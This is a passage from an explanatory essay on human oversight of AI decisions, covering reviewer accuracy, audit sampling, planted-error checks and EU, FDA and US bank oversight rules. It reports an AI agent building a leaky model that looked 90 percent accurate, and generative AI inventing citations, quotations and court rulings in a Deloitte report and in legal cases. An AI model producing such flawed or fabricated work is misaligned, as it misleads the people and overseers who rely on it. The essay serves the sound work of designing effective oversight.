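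The objection about timing is the weakest, because it applies equally to every track record. The objection about the time human review takes is harder to answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians spent more than ten minutes on each case and did not outperform a system working without a physician. Everett and colleagues are more hopeful, pointing to earlier research on cancer in tissue samples, in which researchers trained a system to be strongest where pathologists were weakest and to decide when to hand a case over. Such designs could work, but they will need updating as the systems improve.

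Much of the dispute arises because people compare a physician using AI with different alternatives. If a patient would otherwise see a physician without AI, a rise in accuracy from 75 to 85 percent is a large benefit, even if the system alone would have reached 87 percent. A hospital that could let the system decide alone has to ask what the physician's time adds, which may be something other than accuracy.

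### Forecasting, where the two are close

Review is one way to combine two opinions, but another may be better when the two are about equally good. In forecasting, the best AI systems are now about as good as professionals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026 from the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question on the site's own scale, which is a statistical tie. The result in spring 2026 was similarly close, but a year before that the professionals had led by 20 points. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before.

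With two forecasts of similar quality, nobody needs the last word, because one can average them. If a person states the probability p and a bot states r, the Brier score of the average is

(person's score + bot's score)/2 − (p − r)²/4

Suppose the person forecasts a 60 percent chance of an event, the bot forecasts 80 percent, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.04 (lower is better), which average 0.10, while the averaged forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09. The averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the two scores, and its advantage grows as the two forecasts move further apart.

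The average of the two forecasts can still do worse than the better forecaster, as it did here. Over many questions, it beats both forecasters only if the gap between their scores is less than half the mean squared difference between their forecasts. If their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the gap must be below 0.02. Tied scores meet this condition, so the professionals' forecasts should still be useful even though the bots now score as well.

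Averaging doesn't work for a choice between surgery and medication, or between two explanations of a fall in sales. Somebody has to choose.

### Reviewers who do not understand the work

A reviewer can correct an error only after noticing it. The study of 20 professionals by Iqbal and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, shows how the correction rate can fall to zero. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a stand-in for that outcome. Without intervention, the agent usually built the stand-in from measures of how people worked, then used the same measures to predict it. The model appeared to be at least 90 percent accurate because its inputs had been used to define the outcome.

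Fifteen participants ended up with a model, and eleven of the models had this flaw. None of those eleven participants noticed it, although four were experts. Two participants asked an agent to check or criticize the work. Both handed in complete reports but missed the flaw.

Participants who kept more of the decisions for themselves understood their work better (a correlation of 0.73) but finished less of it (−0.59). One designer completed everything but could not explain afterwards how the model worked. Trust in AI correlated with confidence in the result but not with its quality. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they would be. The study was small, all the participants worked for one company, and the time limit made it hard to both understand the work and finish it, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

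In a second task, participants reviewed a flawed report without AI. More than half caught most of the errors that were visible in the text, such as leaving out everyone who did not use the software under study. Almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. An organization that wants a real check should therefore give the reviewer enough time and knowledge to make that comparison, since approval from someone who has read only the summary adds little.

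### Reasons other than accuracy

UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They argue that doctors must remain responsible for weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and owning the outcome, however accurate AI becomes. Weighing a patient's circumstances resembles the shop owner's position, because only she can say how bad a £15,000 loss would be for her. Her values must enter the decision, but she could tell the agent what they are and let it do the arithmetic. Still, people often discover what they care about only when they see the options, which is a good reason to let her look at the result before anyone acts on it.

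**Accountability.** Unlike an AI system, a physician can explain a decision to a family, pay damages or lose a license. But holding someone responsible is fair only if they had a real chance to judge the case. One designer in the study by Iqbal and colleagues said they would not let the AI produce a result in one go if they had to answer to leadership for it.

Liability can also distort the decision. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If so, a physician has a reason to follow the system even when she thinks it is wrong. She would wrongly override it less often, but she would also correct fewer of its errors, and patients most need her judgment when the system is wrong.

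Someone whose credit application is rejected may want the right to contest the decision with a person who can change it. This requires a human decision only when somebody objects, not human approval of every application in advance.

The manager may have information the agent lacks, for example that head office moved two accounts to another region. In that case the agent's explanation is wrong, however good its record is. The manager can overrule it, but it is often better to add the fact to the data and rerun the analysis, since the accounts may explain only part of the fall. Given what happened in the trial by Everett and colleagues, the manager should add only the fact, without any opinion about what it means.

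Many people want this kind of division. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 US adults who had used AI each judged one possible use of AI agents in each of nine areas of life, from a total of 45 uses. They often wanted AI to do much of the work while a person stayed involved or kept final authority, and they wanted less automation where they expected it to make an activity less fulfilling. These preferences are a reason to offer a human decision where doing so has few drawbacks, though they don't show that the decision will be more accurate.

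### Reviewing the cases most likely to be wrong

The reviewer in the first example lowered accuracy by checking everything. Suppose the same system's confidence is informative. It has low confidence in 20 of 100 cases and is right in 11 of them, and it is right in 72 of the other 80, which again makes 83. If the reviewer sees only the 20 doubtful cases, with the same rates as before, the expected result is

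83 + 9 × 0.30 − 11 × 0.10 = 84.6

right answers instead of 79.8. The reviewer has not become any better, but there are now almost as many errors to correct as right answers to spoil. Appeals may work in the same way. People who contest a decision are more likely than others to have been treated wrongly, and they often bring new information. The method fails on errors that the system makes with high confidence, so somebody should also check a random sample of the other 80.

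A laboratory test or a specialist can settle a disagreement instead of either side. In the first example, the reviewer disputes 8.3 right answers and corrects 5.1 wrong ones. Settling those 13.4 disputes conclusively would raise accuracy to about 88 percent, whereas letting the reviewer settle them lowers it to 80. Whether this is worth doing depends on the price of the test, since the organization would pay for 13.4 tests to correct 5.1 errors. In the example of the manager and the agent, the £200 customer survey would serve as the test.

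## Organizing oversight and responsibility

Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer works only if somebody has decided beforehand which cases count as doubtful. Suppose the company now uses its sales agent in every region and receives 1,000 recommendations a year, from reordering stock to cutting prices. It can't examine each one as closely as the manager examined the northern decline, so it needs rules about which ones to check, what to record, who can stop a decision and what happens after a mistake.

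### Decisions that need an independent judgment

In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. OCC (2026) suggests classifying each use by the consequences of failure, the power the bank gives the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists further factors, including reversibility.

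The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. In the sales company, monitoring is enough for stock orders, because the company can return or discount surplus goods. A region-wide price cut needs approval, since customers will notice if the company reverses it.

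A manager who approves an AI agent's case for a price cut after finding no fault in it has learned only that the case is plausible. An independent judgment requires a colleague to work from the sales records without seeing the agent's conclusion. This might take a day, so the company should reserve it for decisions that would do serious damage if wrong or that depend on a judgment call, such as which shops to count.

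### Records, stopping and error reports

| When | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before consulting the agent | The question, the options, the manager's provisional choice and what would count as success | People later remember the agent's arguments as their own |
| After consulting it | The agent's version and instructions, its answer, the sources someone opened, the final decision and the reason for any change | Shows how often the agent changes decisions, and which checks took place |
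| When the outcome is known | What happened, and the cost of any mistake | Supplies the track record |

Keeping a full record of every stock order would take more time than it saves. For routine decisions, the software can automatically save the agent's version and answer. People can fill in the rest of the record for decisions that need approval.

Any reviewer should be able to pause a decision without asking permission. Only someone who did not propose the decision should be able to lift the pause, and they should have to write down why. Otherwise, a regional director who wants a price cut, for example, may be able to lift a reviewer's pause at will.

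A confirmed error by an AI system usually calls for a wider search than a human error, because the system may have made the same mistake elsewhere. If the agent missed two accounts that head office moved out of the north, someone should check whether it also counted them as growth in the region that received them. Reports should include errors that a reviewer caught before they caused harm, because these also show where the agent fails.

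### Auditing a random sample

To learn how many errors get past its reviewers, the company can draw a random sample of approved recommendations and check each one thoroughly. Suppose it checks n of them and finds no errors. The usual upper limit on the error rate e is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 300 recommendations contains no errors, we can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. With an error-free sample of 60, that limit is about 5 percent, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would take an error-free sample of about 3,000.

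Finding a few errors raises the limit.

| Errors found in 300 | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

The company should fix the sample size in advance rather than respond to an error by sampling until the limit falls below 1 percent, because each extension gives a bad system another chance to pass. After one error, the limit would fall below 1 percent at 473 recommendations if no more errors turned up.

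A rule that allows no errors would be too strict. A system with an error rate of 0.5 percent will produce at least one error in a sample of 300 about 78 percent of the time. If the company considers 1 percent acceptable, it could suspend the agent when an audit of 300 finds seven or more errors. At a true rate of 1 percent, this would happen by chance in about 3 percent of audits. If the rate had risen to 4 percent, the audit would trigger a suspension about 96 percent of the time.

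The 1 percent limit applies to all the recommendations taken together. If only 30 of the 300 audited were about prices, finding no errors in those 30 supports an error rate below 9.5 percent for price recommendations, which could cost the company the most. The company should therefore draw a separate sample for expensive decisions. The 1 percent limit is also correct only if auditors notice every error in the recommendations they check. If they notice 60 percent of errors, the limit rises to 0.99/0.6, or about 1.7 percent.

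### Planting known errors

The company can measure how much its reviewers notice by slipping known errors into their work. Suppose it plants 40 errors over a year and reviewers catch 26 of them, or 65 percent (95 percent Wilson interval 50 to 78 percent). In the same year, they find 13 real errors in the agent's 1,000 recommendations. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the agent made about

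13 / 0.65 = 20

errors, of which seven got through. Allowing for the uncertainty in the catch rate, the number that got through could be anywhere from about 4 to 13.

This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones. A misplaced decimal point is easier to spot than a causal explanation that overlooks a change in the accounts, so the company should plant errors copied from its own reports. Reviewers who know that one recommendation in ten contains a planted error may also be more alert than usual. The company needs to plant errors sparingly, keep a list of them, and remove each one before anybody acts on it. It should also count how often reviewers reject sound recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

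Two reviewers who work separately can also provide an estimate of how many errors remain, without anyone planting errors. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and eight are the same, the second reviewer found two-thirds of the first one's errors. If the second reviewer found the same share of all errors, the total is 10/(2/3) = 15. Together they found 14, which leaves about one. The estimate is too low when some errors are hard for everybody to see.

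### How the cost of a mistake sets the amount of checking

Suppose a check costs £20 of somebody's time, the agent is wrong 2 percent of the time, and a reviewer catches 65 percent of errors. Checking a stock order that would lose £200 if it were wrong saves an average of

0.02 × 0.65 × £200 = £2.60

so the company should let it through and rely on the audit. A mistaken price cut would cost the regional manager £15,000, and checking that recommendation saves £195 on average. The break-even point is a loss of about £1,540.

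The same calculation shows how many reviewers should check a price cut. After one review, 0.7 percent of recommendations still contain an uncaught error, so a second reviewer with unrelated blind spots would save about £68 and a third about £24. A fourth would save £8, less than the £20 cost. For the shop owner, who considers the same loss as bad as losing £40,000, a fourth review would be worth about £22, which is more than it costs.

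In practice, reviewers share blind spots. If nobody in the sales department knows about the moved accounts, three reviewers from sales will miss them just as one would, so the second check should go to someone in the accounts department. The calculation also leaves out the harm done when reviewers overrule good advice, which can outweigh the benefit of review when the agent is very accurate.

### A report to the Australian government

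In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report that contained invented sources. Released correspondence and press accounts make it possible to follow what happened:

1. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review a welfare system that automatically penalizes jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.
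2. Deloitte completed the final report, dated 4 July 2025, and the department put it on its website.
3. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, told journalists that the 237-page report was "full of fabricated references", as Fortune (2025) reported. One press enquiry, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released, questioned the report's references to works by Lisa Burton Crawford. They included a 2021 book on the welfare agency Centrelink, complete with page numbers.
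4. The *Australian Financial Review* published the academics' concerns on 22 August, and the Department of Finance asked Deloitte for an explanation. On 27 August, the employment department sent Deloitte a second press enquiry, this time about court cases.
5. In early October, a revised version appeared. It disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system, and the department said Deloitte had confirmed that "some footnotes and references were incorrect". The original had also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.
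6. Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, or 22 percent. Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a party press release on a Senate hearing, adds that the finance department had learned of the errors from the media.

Opening the cited sources would have caught this, and a random sample would probably have been enough. If one reference in ten was invented, a sample of 30 would have had a 96 percent chance of including at least one invented reference. Deloitte should have made this check before delivery, and the department could have repeated it before accepting the report. A second person reading the text for sense would probably have missed the problem, because an invented reference looks like a real one.

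The department could also have asked for a record of how Deloitte was using AI. According to People Matters, Deloitte used GPT-4o under the department's own license but disclosed this only with the revised report.

Deloitte said that the errors did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. This may be true, since a review of a computer system can rest mostly on tests and documents rather than academic literature. But checking the references can't confirm it, and a reader who has found invented evidence in one part of a report has good reason to ask for the evidence behind the rest.

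*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a health report for a Canadian province cited fake studies under real researchers' names. *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 cases in 2026 in the courts of England and Wales with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI system had invented. Here too, looking up the source would have revealed the error.

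### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include many in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, but probably not the sales agent. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

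- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of possible automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

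None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing the high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question the requirement to make people aware of automation bias. They argue that the causes of the bias don't match how the Act divides responsibility between the company that provides a system and the organization that uses it. For example, the provider can put a warning on the screen, but the organization decides how many cases each person must review in an hour. Their criticism is persuasive, especially since physicians who had spent 20 hours learning about AI's limits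 still did worse when its advice contained planted errors.

Software that advises health professionals can count as a medical device, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law exempts such software if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, and it must support a professional's decision instead of replacing it. Professionals must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

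FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on these conditions. To meet the last one, FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for and what data it needs, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and report the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and anything missing or unexpected in the data. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. FDA would treat a tool that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours as a device, while a similar tool for long-term risk might not be regulated. The guidance links urgency to automation bias, citing only a 2004 conference paper.

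A physician can review the basis for a recommendation without following the computation inside a language model. In one of FDA's examples, software ranks cancer drugs, identifies the clinical studies behind the ranking, and summarizes each study's strength. The physician can read those studies and decide whether they fit the patient, but they don't show her which studies the software left out. A list of sources is still a better basis for review than a model's written explanation, which may not give the reasons that produced the ranking and, without sources, leaves her little to review.

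Finance relies less on the person who uses the output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three US bank regulators issued jointly in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. They examine a model's assumptions and data, usually before its first use, and later compare its output with actual outcomes. The guidance also warns that several models can fail together if they share data or assumptions.

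A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from this guidance because they are too new and fast-changing. Banks must still choose suitable controls for these systems themselves. The OCC's November framework does cover them. It uses the term "Super Intelligence", taken from a September 2026 executive order, for AI in general. The framework guides examiners and, as Morrison Foerster notes, creates no enforceable requirements for banks.

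| Text | Who checks | What the checker must be able to do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system in use | Notice malfunctions, resist over-reliance, override or stop the system | Law, but applies only from December 2027 |
| FDA guidance | The clinician treating the patient | Judge the basis of each recommendation, with enough time to do so | The condition is law, and FDA's advice on meeting it is not binding |
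| Federal Reserve guidance | Independent experts | Test the model, compare it with outcomes and get it changed | Not binding, and excludes generative AI |

The finance approach makes the most realistic demands on people, because it doesn't depend on a busy person spotting an error at the moment of decision. It gives experts time, data and the power to change the model. Its weakness is that it relies on comparing output with outcomes, which are easy to obtain for loan defaults but scarce for explanations of a fall in sales. For the sales agent, the company would have to combine independent audits with the kind of review FDA describes, in which the manager can open the evidence behind each recommendation.

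### Whether required review protects people or shifts blame

Supporters of mandatory human review can point out that even imperfect reviewers prevent harm. A reviewer who catches 65 percent of errors spares nearly two-thirds of the people those errors would have hurt. Human review also has benefits besides accuracy, discussed earlier, such as having someone to hear objections. Without a legal requirement, an organization under pressure to cut costs might remove the reviewer, leaving nobody able to stop the system.

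Responsibility also gives people a reason to check. A barrister who must answer for every authority cited in court has a strong motive to look each one up, which takes only minutes. In another of the English cases, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's personal statement that would produce the highest possible sentence. The judges said that no officer should prepare a statement this way, and the police force removed the officer from frontline duty. That does not seem like scapegoating, because the officer chose both the tool and the instruction.

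Critics reply that many reviewers have no such control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the human operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. Suppose a reviewer has to review 200 recommendations a day, 2 percent of which are wrong, and catches 65 percent of the errors. About 1.4 errors will get through each day, or more than 300 in a working year. All of them will have the signature of the reviewer, and none that of the executive who chose the system and set the workload.

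A reviewer can also make a poor system look acceptable. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economic researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it. An organization may add a reviewer's signature instead of fixing the system if that costs less. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, would shift the burden to the institution. Before using a system, it would have to justify that choice, show that the proposed oversight works, and get approval from the public or its representatives.

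Human review protects people when the reviewer has the time, information and authority to change the result. Otherwise, it mainly shifts blame. An organization can check whether its reviewers are able to catch errors by planting some under normal working conditions. If nearly all reviewers catch an invented court case, it is fair to hold a person responsible for approving one. But when only one in ten catches a certain kind of error, the responsibility belongs to whoever kept the arrangement despite knowing that figure, or never measured it.
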